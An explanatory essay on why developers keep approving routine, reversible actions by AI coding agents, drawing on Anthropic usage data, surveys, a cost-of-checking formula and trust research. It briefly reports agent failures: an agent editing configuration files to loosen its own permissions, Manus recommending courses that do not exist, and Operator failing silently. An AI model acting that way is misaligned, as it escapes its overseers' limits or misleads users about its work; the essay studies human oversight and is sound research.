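# Why people keep supervising routine, reversible actions by AI agents

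## What needs explaining about human approval of low-risk agent actions?

A coding agent is a program, built on a large language model, that writes and changes software for a user. Such agents have spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers reported using them in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

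Many of these agents stop and ask before they act. Suppose a developer tells one to correct a misspelled label on a web page. The agent finds the line to change, shows the developer the old and new versions, and asks whether to allow or deny the edit. The developer reads both lines and presses "allow". The project uses a version control program such as Git, which keeps earlier saved states of every file, so the developer could have restored the old line with a single command.

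Checking a routine, reversible action by an AI agent can take a person a few seconds, and fixing the mistake that the check guards against can take about as long, provided somebody notices it. People still supervise many such actions, and there are several competing explanations.

### Agents, tool calls and approval prompts

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the main source of usage figures on this question, comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It defines an agent, for practical purposes, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other programs or sending messages to other agents. Each such action is a tool call. The model outputs a structured request, the software around it carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then picks its next step. Correcting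 the label might take three tool calls to search for the text, read the file and edit it.

An agent that makes a mistake may already have changed a file, rather than just giving its user a bad answer as a chatbot would. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* adds that agents working with less human oversight have more room to misread what a user wants.

An approval prompt is a request for the user to allow or deny an action before the agent takes it, such as running a command, changing a file or reaching an outside resource. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these prompts and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Most products therefore also offer some form of auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking.

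Approving an action beforehand is only one way to supervise an agent. The developer with the misspelled label could instead have watched the agent work and interrupted if it opened the wrong file, or read the changed line afterwards. Supervision here means any of these, and a human in the loop is a person who takes part in the agent's work by approving, steering or checking what it does. The timing matters because a person can prevent an error at an approval prompt, whereas a later review can correct it only as far as its effects can be undone.

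Developers combine several forms of supervision. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, 52.3% said they check the result afterward, and 50.5% said they set limits before the agent starts. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, 57% watched the output and stepped in when needed, and 56% inspected diffs, which show the changes to a file line by line. Both surveys relied on volunteers to describe their own habits, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But in both surveys they add up to well over 100%, which means some respondents reported more than one form of supervision. A developer who has switched off approval prompts may therefore still be supervising in other ways.

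*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) uses a broader notion of oversight. Besides monitoring and later review, it includes the settings and instructions developers use to constrain an agent in advance, and the planning that developer and agent do together so that the agent has the key requirements. A well-briefed agent makes fewer mistakes that need catching later. But briefing an agent doesn't check any particular action, and the puzzle about the one-line edit is about such checks.

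The last term is reversibility, which means that somebody can undo an action's effects, with some effort, once they notice it was wrong. Salerno and colleagues distinguish actions by their consequences rather than by the type of command. They treat deleting a file that is easy to restore as very different from making a system change that nobody can undo. One of their interviewees relied on backups and Git so that changes could be undone.

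An error's noticeability, the likelihood that a user discovers it after the agent has acted, is separate from how easy it is to undo. A wrong label is visible on the page, but a wrong rounding rule in the code that computes invoices could go unnoticed for months, even though Git would reverse either change just as easily.

### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how often a person is present when an agent acts. The figures came from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on its public API, which other companies and individual programmers use to build Claude into their own products. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API calls belong to the same piece of work, so it analyzed each call separately. Privacy constraints kept its researchers from reading the calls, so Claude classified them instead. Claude used each call's context, including the conversation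 so far and the system prompt (the standing instructions from the product's builder), to estimate such things as how complex the task was and how involved a person was.

By this method, 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible; Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

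Irreversible actions, at about 8,000 of nearly a million calls, are far too rare to account for all the human involvement. People appeared to be involved in roughly 73% of the calls that Claude did not flag as irreversible. The exact share ranges from 72.8%, if a person was involved in every flagged call, to 73.6%, if a person was involved in none. Anthropic's post does not break involvement down by reversibility, so it doesn't show whether people attend more to irreversible actions.

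Anthropic found that human involvement was more common on simple tasks than on complex ones, a result it concedes may look counterintuitive. On tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls had some form of human involvement. On tasks of high complexity, such as writing a compiler or hunting unaided for unknown security holes, the share was 67%.

Anthropic gives two likely explanations. The first is that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, each user instruction sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred, according to *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The second is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to grant Claude Code more independence. Applying this second explanation to the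 API is conjecture, because the evidence comes from Claude Code and Anthropic cannot measure how long API users have been working with agents.

Both explanations are plausible, but they account only for the 67%, by giving reasons why supervision decreases as tasks grow. Neither explains why a person is involved at all when an agent changes one line in a file under version control. A quick check is easy to do, but it could still waste a few seconds.

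Some of the 87% may simply be people who typed an instruction and waited for the result, without deciding to supervise anything. Anthropic counted any form of involvement, not just answering approval prompts, so these people would count as present. Small requests finish quickly, and the person who made one is probably still at the keyboard when the edit happens. The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasts around 45 seconds.

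### How far the shares can be trusted

When Anthropic's researchers checked the classifier's results by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that a call had no human involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. The post itself doesn't give a rate for this error. Because of it, the company treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. (A footnote to the overall shares applies the phrase "upper bound" to the 80% and not to the 73%, which is odd because the main text gives 80% as the share with any kind of safeguard.)

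Such errors would have to be common to explain the whole gap between simple and complex tasks. If every judgement of human involvement on the complex tasks was right, 23% of those on the simple tasks would have to be wrong to bring the 87% down to 67%. Nothing in the post suggests an error rate that high. However, Anthropic illustrates the problem with a transcript that contains a user's message only because software is moderating or analysing it, and sorting a message is a short job that might well count as minimally complex. The gap is therefore probably real, but possibly smaller than twenty points.

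Complexity is also a poor stand-in for risk, and a worse one for reversibility. Sending an email to a customer can take a single step, but it can't be undone. Writing a compiler takes many steps, but the developer can delete the result if it is bad. Anthropic separately asked Claude to score the risk and autonomy of tool calls from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records, a fairly simple task, scored 4.4 for risk, among the higher averages in the sample. Routine checks on whether a computer system was running properly scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The 87% therefore describes simple tasks, most of which are presumably low-risk and reversible, given how rare risky or irreversible actions are overall. It doesn't measure how often people supervise low-risk, reversible actions.

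Even the overall 0.8% should be read with care, because the other 99.2% includes reads and searches, which leave nothing to undo, as well as edits that somebody could reverse and might have to. The mix of tools is also changing. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 published tools for agents, estimates that tools that act on the world, rather than perceive or reason, grew from 27% of all tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

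A bigger difficulty in inferring motives from these numbers is that the people approving actions may not have chosen to do so. Anthropic's API customers mostly build products, and they decide when those products pause for approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the general point that, even with an agent's capabilities held fixed, its developer can choose how much it does without the user, and so whether the user acts more like an operator, an approver or an observer.

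*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), for example, describes a platform for running scientific computations with the help of agents, where the platform's operators set the approval policy for every agent. Agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without approval. They need approval every time they submit a workflow. They also need it to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an unprompted change to certain configuration files could loosen the agent's own permissions. A scientist who confirms a submission is a human in the loop, but because the operators require her approval, her click is evidence of their caution and only weak evidence of her own. Unlike in the opening example, these operators let the routine, recoverable edit through without approval.

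The 73% figure combines users' choices with builders' policies, and nobody outside those products can work out how much each contributes. Claude Code has a similar problem because it asks for approval of each action by default.

Several further limits bear on the numbers in different directions:

- A builder may have people review an agent's output downstream, where Anthropic cannot see them. The 73% is an upper bound on the involvement visible around a call, and total supervision could be higher.
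- The sample consists of calls, not people or products. A deployment that edits files hundreds of times weighs hundreds of times as much as one that acts once, and software engineering supplies nearly half of all the calls.
- Claude could not distinguish real work from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions look like security evaluations.
- A person can be in the loop and barely looking. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% said that they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

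The calls also date from late 2025 and early 2026, and the laboratories have published usage data since. Anthropic's later study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. It measures who made the decisions, not how often users approved actions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In a typical session, then, a user who approves an edit is mostly accepting a choice the agent has made.

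People are handing more and longer work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. In May 2026, more than 70% of users gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. These figures do not measure whether people still look at one-line edits. Anthropic's sample from February remains the best available estimate of how often they do.

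### Five possible reasons

A classifier that detects a person in a transcript does not record why the person is there. Suppose the developer with the misspelled label chose to see the edit before it happened. Three explanations are most common. She may believe the agent makes mistakes more often than it does, which is distrust in the sense used here. She may know something relevant that the agent does not, such as that the legal department has fixed the label's wording, which is missing context. Or she may know accurately how often the agent makes mistakes and judge that checking two lines is worth the few seconds it takes, which is rational caution.

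Studies of how people work with agents suggest two rival explanations. The developer may value having the final say over her code, regardless of whether it improves the result. Or she may never have decided whether to supervise the agent, but left the product's default approval prompts on and got into the habit of pressing "allow".

One person can have several of these reasons at once, but they would call for different remedies. A better record of the agent's reliability might reassure a developer who distrusts it, but it wouldn't help one who is supervising in order to give the agent information about the legal department.

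## What does each explanation predict?

Suppose the developer with the misspelled label needs ten seconds to read the two lines and press "allow". Whether that is worth doing depends on how much she would lose, on average, by letting the edit through unread. A short formula gives that loss. Each of the five explanations concerns a different part of the formula, so each predicts that different changes to an agent would make people supervise it less.

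### The value of one check

The formula has six quantities:

- p is the chance, as the user sees it, that the action is wrong.
- q is the chance that a check catches the error, if there is one.
- d is the chance that the user notices the error later if she did not catch it beforehand.
- r is the cost of undoing the action once she has noticed.
- L is the loss if nobody notices.
- c is the cost of the check.

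An error that slips through costs r if the user notices it later and L if nobody does, so its average cost is d × r + (1 − d) × L. A check saves that cost only when the action is wrong and the user spots the problem, which happens with probability p × q. Checking therefore pays when

p × q × [d × r + (1 − d) × L] > c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer thinks 5% of such edits are wrong and that she would catch 60% of the wrong ones by reading them. She would later notice 90% of the errors she missed and need five minutes to undo each. An error that nobody notices wastes two hours, so an error that slips through wastes 16.5 minutes on average. Reading prevents such an error in 3% of edits, which saves an average of about 30 seconds per edit, more than the ten seconds it takes.

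If she thought only 1% of the edits were wrong, the check would be worth about 6 seconds and she should skip it. If p stayed at 5% but she was sure to notice every error later, the check would be worth 9 seconds, and she should still skip it, though only just.

Most of a check's value in this example comes from errors that nobody notices. They are a tenth of the errors that slip through, but they contribute 12 of the 16.5 minutes. If Git let the developer undo any edit in ten seconds instead of five minutes, but she still overlooked one error in ten, a check would be worth about 22 seconds.

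People overlook errors when they check, so q should be below 100%. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in user studies that participants who read a list of an agent's steps missed small but important errors.

The cost of a check, c, includes more than reading time. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention, and they count separately the interruption, the time the person takes to answer, and the delay in finishing the task. A prompt barely interrupts a developer who is still looking at the screen when it appears. If she has started on something else, she could lose much more than ten seconds to the same two-line edit.

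The formula, applied to one action at a time, gives the same answer for every action with the same values, so a user should check all of them or none. This changes when errors build on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model in which the harm from an unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In its example, the harm from a single action is only a third of the burden of reviewing it. That alone would favor reviewing nothing, yet the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The model is conceptual and its parameters are not estimates, but it shows how a sensible user could check some minor, low-risk edits and let others through.

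### Horvitz on when software should ask

Software designers have long used the same kind of calculation. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applies it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask her, or fill in a calendar entry.

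Horvitz gives each option two utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, one for the case where the user wants the service and one for the case where she doesn't. The software weights the two by their probabilities to get the option's expected utility, then picks the option with the highest. This typically produces two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the service. The software does nothing below the lower threshold, asks her between the two, and acts above the upper one.

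The less harm a mistake does, the lower the upper threshold, as an example with invented utilities shows. Acting is worth 1 if the user wants the entry and 0 if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0.3 if she wants it and 1 if she doesn't, and asking is worth 0.9 if she wants it and 0.8 if she doesn't. The software should then ask whenever the probability that she wants the entry is between 25% and 89%. If an unwanted entry is easy to delete, so that acting wrongly is worth 0.6, it should ask only up to 67%. If acting wrongly is worth 0.8, the same as a needless question, it should never ask.

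*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents built on language models. Its agent asks a question only if it expects the answer to improve its final choice enough to outweigh the burden on the user. An approval prompt is also a question to the user, with two possible answers, but the product's settings usually determine whether the agent asks it, rather than an estimate of the benefit.

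LookOut's users could also set the thresholds themselves, without stating any utilities. Horvitz points out that such a threshold implies some set of utilities. But many different sets produce the same threshold, so we can't tell from the threshold which one the user has. Inferring motives from approvals has the same problem. A developer who reads an edit must have thought it worthwhile, if she thought about it at all, but she might have assumed a high p, a high L or a low c.

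### Checks within a long task

Supervising a long task is harder than approving one edit because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) model how often an agent should stop for confirmation during such a task. They first watched eight people use commercial agents on five tasks each. Participants looked at the result and, if it seemed wrong, usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. In five of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an error.

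In the model, each step has some probability of being correct, and one wrong step makes every later state wrong. Frequent checks take up the user's time, but rare checks leave her more steps to search through when something has gone wrong and give the agent more to redo. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time.

The best schedule depends heavily on the agent's reliability. For a simulated task of 16 steps, the algorithm schedules a check after nearly every step if each step has at most a 70% chance of being right. At 99%, it schedules only the final check. Checks also become rarer when errors are quicker to find or the work is quicker to redo. The time the user spends telling the agent what to fix makes no difference, because she has to do that no matter when she finds the error. For the same reason, the formula for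 a single approval leaves out the time spent giving the agent the right label.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks at the points given by the model and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them.

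Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent's error came early in the task and about 2% when it came in the middle, but they made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late.

This is good evidence that some checking saves time on long tasks with an unreliable agent. It is weaker evidence about the one-line edit, partly because every trial in the comparison contained an error. At the reliabilities Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of such tasks would finish without one, and intermediate checks in those tasks would only add time. The trials also compared intermediate checks with a single check at the end, not with an approval prompt for every action. Finally, the model assumes that a user who checks a wrong result always recognises it as wrong, so it has no counterpart to L, which supplied most of the value of a check in the developer's case.

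The participants' preference for intermediate checks is also hard to interpret. Many said the checks saved time and reduced errors, which fits rational caution, but people who simply like to be in control would probably have preferred them too.

### Where the five explanations enter the formula

Distrust means that the developer's estimate of p is higher than the agent's true error rate. If she believes that 5% of edits are wrong when only 1% are, she thinks the check saves 30 seconds on average when it really saves 6. The check takes ten seconds, so she loses about four on average.

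People can also underestimate how often agents fail. Zhou and colleagues found that many participants considered the shopping task trivial and expected it to need few checks, although agents often failed at it. People who believe this supervise too little, so their mistake cannot explain why anyone checks a routine edit.

Missing context raises the true p, and giving the agent the relevant facts lowers it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent building a daily sales report, which needs to know which time zone defines a business day. However capable the agent is, it may guess wrong. If missing facts of this kind account for four of the five percentage points in the developer's p, telling the agent those facts lowers the value of a check from 30 seconds to 6.

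The agent can find some missing facts in old files or messages without asking a person. In the model by Wang and colleagues, each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records, until asking becomes the better choice. The explanation is strongest for facts that nobody has written down. A developer may not realise that such a fact matters until she sees an edit that violates it, in which case she could hardly have put it in her instructions.

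Rational caution leaves the formula unchanged. The user's p is accurate, and checking is worthwhile because errors are hard to undo or easy to overlook. This explanation overlaps with missing context, since a developer who checks her agent's edits because she knows it lacks some facts is also being rational. To separate the two, we can attribute supervision to missing context if it stops once the agent has the facts, and to rational caution if it is still worthwhile afterwards.

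The final say adds a benefit, v, that does not depend on p. The user checks when v plus the value of catching errors exceeds c. If v alone exceeds c, she will want to approve the edit even if she is certain that it is correct. Of the other explanations, only habit could also explain this. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for deciding when agents should act or ask, includes the general result that a question has no positive value as information if the answer changes no belief, authorization or later action. A developer who already knows that she will press "allow" learns nothing useful from the prompt, but she may still value the fact that the edit needed her permission.

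A user whose product asks for approval by default will turn the prompts off only if she expects the time saved to outweigh the trouble of changing the setting. The developer who correctly believes that 1% of edits are wrong loses a net four seconds on each ten-second check. If she needs five minutes to find the auto-approve setting and work out what it permits, she recovers that time after 75 approvals. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click every ten seconds, and at that rate 75 approvals take less than 15 minutes.

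So the few minutes it takes to turn the prompts off cannot explain why a frequent user would keep them on for months. Either she has some other reason, or she keeps them on out of habit and has never worked out whether turning them off would be worthwhile. Habit can also lower q. If she presses "allow" without reading, q is close to zero and the check catches almost nothing.

Defaults should matter most when a check is worth about as much as the effort it takes, because the gain from changing the setting is then too small to justify even a little effort. Routine, reversible edits probably fit this description. Someone who would lose a day's work to a bad deletion has a much stronger reason to find the right setting.

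### Four changes and their predicted effects

The table shows what should happen to supervision of routine edits after each of four changes if one explanation accounted for all of that supervision. The last change applies to a product that used to ask for approval by default.

| Explanation | User sees an accurate track record | Agent receives the user's context | Guaranteed undo and error alerts | Agent acts without asking by default |
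|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Falls | Little change | Falls | Little change, as users turn prompts back on |
| Missing context | Little change | Falls | Falls, if alerts cover errors that only the user would recognise | Little change, as users turn prompts back on |
| Rational caution | Little change | Falls only if the context makes errors rarer | Falls | Little change, as users turn prompts back on |
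| Final say | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change, as users turn prompts back on |
| Defaults and habit | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls |

Two of these predictions need qualifying. Nobody can build an alert for a wording rule that exists only in the developer's head, so a real undo-and-alert system would reduce supervision due to missing context less than a perfect one would. And a user who wants the final say might be content with being able to reverse an edit afterwards, in which case guaranteed undo would reduce her wish to approve edits in advance. The prediction in the table is based on the assumption that she wants to decide beforehand whether the edit happens.

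Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found an effect similar to the one predicted for guaranteed undo, but in the agent's behavior rather than the user's. They gave an assistant ambiguous questions and used a language model to play the user. In one version the assistant's answer ended the conversation, and in the other the user could correct it. An assistant that weighed the benefit of asking against the benefit of acting asked fewer clarifying questions when corrections were possible, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total. This supports the logic of the prediction but doesn't show that real people relax when they can undo an agent's mistakes.

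Even if they do relax, that would not reveal whether they had been distrustful or cautious. Suppose two developers both believe that 5% of their agents' edits are wrong, and both need ten seconds for a check. The first is right, but the second's agent errs only 1% of the time. Both value a check at 30 seconds, so both check. If they were guaranteed to learn of every error and be able to undo it in ten seconds, the value of a check would drop to 0.3 seconds for both. Both should then stop checking, so an experiment that guaranteed undo would get the same result from each. They should stop even if they thought every edit was wrong, because a check would then be worth only 6 seconds, less than the ten it takes.

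The two developers differ in whether the error rate they believe in matches the measured one. An accurate track record should change the second developer's mind but not the first's. However, a user who supervises less after seeing the record did not necessarily have a wrong estimate, because people also check in order to learn how good an agent is. One participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues compared the agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work she would want to see until he had done the job correctly several times. A track record would spare such a user from having to check for herself, so she might supervise less even if her estimate had been right all along. A researcher would therefore have to ask users for their estimates before showing them the record.

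The comparison also has to use the error rate for the same kind of edit in the same kind of project, counting missed preferences as errors if the user would. An overestimate of that rate does not by itself show that the user checks out of distrust. With the example's other values, a ten-second check is worthwhile whenever more than about 1.7% of edits are wrong. A developer who believes the rate is 5% when it is 2% is too pessimistic about her agent, but checking its edits is still worthwhile at the true rate.

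## Do people supervise because they distrust the agent?

A developer who overestimates how often her agent makes mistakes will check edits that she could sensibly let through. Many people say in surveys that they don't trust AI, so distrust is an obvious explanation for supervision. But when a person says she doesn't trust an agent, her distrust may be justified, and she may still let the agent act unchecked.

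### Trust and reliance

Research on trust in machines is much older than AI agents. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed studies of how people work with autopilots, industrial controllers and similar systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is the resulting behavior, such as leaving the autopilot on.

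In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior. The developer with the misspelled label might believe that 5% of her agent's edits are wrong, feel wary of the agent, and intend to read every edit. Whether she actually reads this one also depends on things like how busy she is. Lee and See point out that operators who trust a system sometimes leave it off because they have no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A developer could likewise trust her agent and keep answering prompts because she has never looked for the auto-approve setting. A wary developer in a hurry might press "allow" without reading.

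Perceived risk matters too. *Trust Us*, a short paper that tries to reconcile competing definitions of trust, proposes that people weigh their trust in a system against the perceived risk before deciding whether to rely on it. Two developers who trust the same agent equally may therefore supervise it differently if one is building a personal website and the other a payroll system. In the formula, they have the same p but different values of L.

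Lee and See call it distrust when a person trusts automation less than its capabilities warrant, and overtrust when the person trusts it more. An example of distrust is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefits. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty showed overtrust when they failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours and run aground. Whether wariness of an agent counts as distrust therefore depends on how reliable the agent is.

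An overestimate of p concerns only the agent's performance. Lee and See argue that people also base their trust on how a system works and on what its designers intended it for. A developer might be wary because she can't follow how the agent chooses its steps, or because she suspects that the company behind it has different aims from hers. A record of few errors wouldn't necessarily remove either worry.

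### What surveys find

Programmers came to distrust AI more in 2025 even as more of them took it up. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) draws on a yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which more than 49,000 developers took part. Of the respondents, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it, and only 3% trusted it highly (ADTmag, 2026). The share who distrusted it was up from 31% a year earlier (The Letter Two, *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises*, 2025). The share who used or planned to use AI tools also rose, from 76% to 84%.

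These developers may have been right to be wary. ADTmag reports that 66% of respondents complained of AI solutions that are almost right but not quite, and 45.2% complained about the time it takes to debug AI-written code. Errors in almost-right code can be overlooked at first and cause problems later. A developer who understood this risk accurately might well report distrust in a survey, and it would be rational for her to check the code.

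The survey is also only a rough guide to which developers distrust which AI tools. Our World in Data cautions that the sample isn't random, because frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the questionnaire. The trust question also covered AI tools in general, so a developer who reported distrust could be doubting a chatbot's answers about an unfamiliar library but still be happy to let an agent correct labels.

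*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) connects trust more directly to what people would hand over. The survey of 289 US adults used 45 short scenarios in nine areas of life, from booking travel to writing code. Each respondent judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area, for a total of 2,601 judgments. Respondents rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do, from none to all, and how much they trusted an AI agent to complete it, from not at all to completely.

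People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more. On five-point scales, each extra point of trust went with 0.47 more points of desired automation (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.53). This estimate adjusts for the area of life and for the respondent's background and answers to several other questions. In a second analysis, which treated the answers as ordered categories, each extra point of trust went with triple the odds of choosing a higher level of automation.

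Of the attitudes in the model, trust was the most strongly linked to desired automation. Wanting the AI to take the lead when working with a human came second, with each point linked to 0.20 more points of desired automation. The figure for expecting to save money was 0.07. General attitude toward AI made no clear difference once the model included trust in the agent for the specific task. This makes sense if people judge agents task by task, and it is another reason to be careful with surveys that ask about AI as a whole.

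Trust and desired automation are strongly linked, but on average respondents trusted AI agents only slightly less than human workers, with mean ratings of 3.02 and 3.41. If trust does cause people to want more automation, then trusting agents as much as human workers would raise desired automation by about 0.18 points, from 2.06 to 2.24 on a scale where 2 means "a moderate amount" and 4 means the entire task. Most of the reluctance to hand over whole tasks would remain.

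The design is correlational, so it is unclear whether trust makes people want more automation. Respondents answered both questions about the same scenario in one sitting, and always stated how much automation they wanted before rating their trust. Someone who has just asked for full automation might give a high trust rating to be consistent. On the other hand, 0.47 could understate trust's full effect, because the model holds constant how much respondents wanted the AI to lead, which trust probably also influences. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so nobody in the study watched an agent work or approved any of its actions. A person can want an agent to do an entire task and still want to look over the result.

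In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 844 work tasks from 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations and from 52 AI experts between January and May 2025. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of the tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on the remaining quarter or so.

Workers rated how much collaboration with the AI a task would need to go well, though Shao and colleagues present the ratings as what the workers desire. A high rating could therefore mean that a worker believed the AI would do the task badly alone, which is closer to distrust than a preference would be.

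The expert ratings can't show whether that belief is wrong, because they are opinions about what AI can do, not counts of its errors. The experts also agreed only moderately on this scale (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Workers know things about their jobs that AI researchers don't, which may explain some of the gap.

When Shao and colleagues asked workers how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% voiced fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% mentioned a lack of trust in AI's accuracy, capability or reliability, 23% mentioned losing their jobs, and 16.3% mentioned the absence of human qualities. Distrust was the most common worry, but only about one worker in eight mentioned it. More might have done so if the question had asked about it. One worker who wanted an AI research assistant gave distrust as the reason for supervising it: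 "I review every answer because we cannot rely on its accuracy." The worker may have been right about the AI systems of early 2025.

### People using agents for the first time

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) reports a study in which 31 people tried Operator and Manus, two commercial agents that can control a web browser. None had used such an agent before. They each did two tasks, with 20 minutes per task, drawn from planning a holiday, making slides and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. Participants said what they were thinking as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

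Several participants said they didn't trust the agents, but they meant different things. One didn't want to hand over Google account details, a security worry that has little to do with how often the agent makes mistakes. Another complained that the agent hadn't asked whether the hotel room should have one bed or two, or what view it should have. The agent lacked information about this participant's preferences, and the participant took that as a reason for distrust. A third would plan a trip by hand first and then compare the agent's plan with their own, which comes closest to distrust in the sense of expecting errors. Some worries about accuracy were correct, as when one participant noticed that Manus had recommended courses that didn't exist.

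Other participants trusted the agents too much, or at least didn't notice when something had gone wrong. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users didn't realize it had failed. Some blamed their own computer or their own ignorance.

So newcomers can be wary of an agent and overlook its failures in the same hour. But their reactions are weak evidence about people who use agents every day, and the tasks were much larger than a one-line edit.

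### What changes with experience

If people supervise because they expect too many errors, they should supervise less as they see how the agent performs. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code users who signed up after September 19, 2025, users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions on full auto-approve, and users with around 750 sessions ran over 40% that way. The rise was gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users slowly build trust.

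However, more experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. If people had only lowered their estimate of p, they would have no obvious reason to step in more often.

Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user who approves each action can reject a bad one before it runs, so she rarely needs to interrupt the agent. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. She may trust the agent more, since she no longer expects to object to most actions, but she still watches it.

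Older research also suggests that people who trust a machine can supervise it well. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who measured participants' general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants with a high tendency to trust caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those with a low tendency. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say the idea needs further study.

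The switch to auto-approve could explain the whole rise in interruptions only if users interrupted far more often in that mode than with manual approval. Suppose 20% of new users' turns and 40% of experienced users' turns run on auto-approve, and both groups interrupt at the same rate within each mode. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns on auto-approve and only 1% of turns with manual approval. Anthropic's post doesn't report the two rates separately. A gap that wide is possible, but it seems more likely that something else also changed.

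Harder tasks could lead experienced users to both auto-approve and interrupt more often, even if their trust in the agent hasn't changed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input, and in its data, users interrupt more often on complex tasks. Approving every step is also less practical when a task has many steps, so users may auto-approve more.

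The rise in auto-approval could also come from a change in the mix of users. The figures compare users at different levels of experience, and only those who kept using Claude Code can appear at 750 sessions. Suppose 20% of new users always auto-approve, the rest never do, and nobody changes their habits. If the auto-approvers are 2.7 times as likely as the rest to reach 750 sessions, they will make up about 40% of the users who get there. Such a difference wouldn't be surprising, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask gets through more work, and people who find the prompts tiresome or the agent unreliable may give up on it.

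Users who reach 750 sessions use the agent unusually often. Anthropic published the figures on February 18, 2026, five months after the earliest of these users could have signed up, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Turning off the prompts saves them far more time than it saves an occasional user, even if both have the same view of the agent's errors. They have also had more chances to discover the setting. Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so some of the rise may just reflect users learning that they can turn it off.

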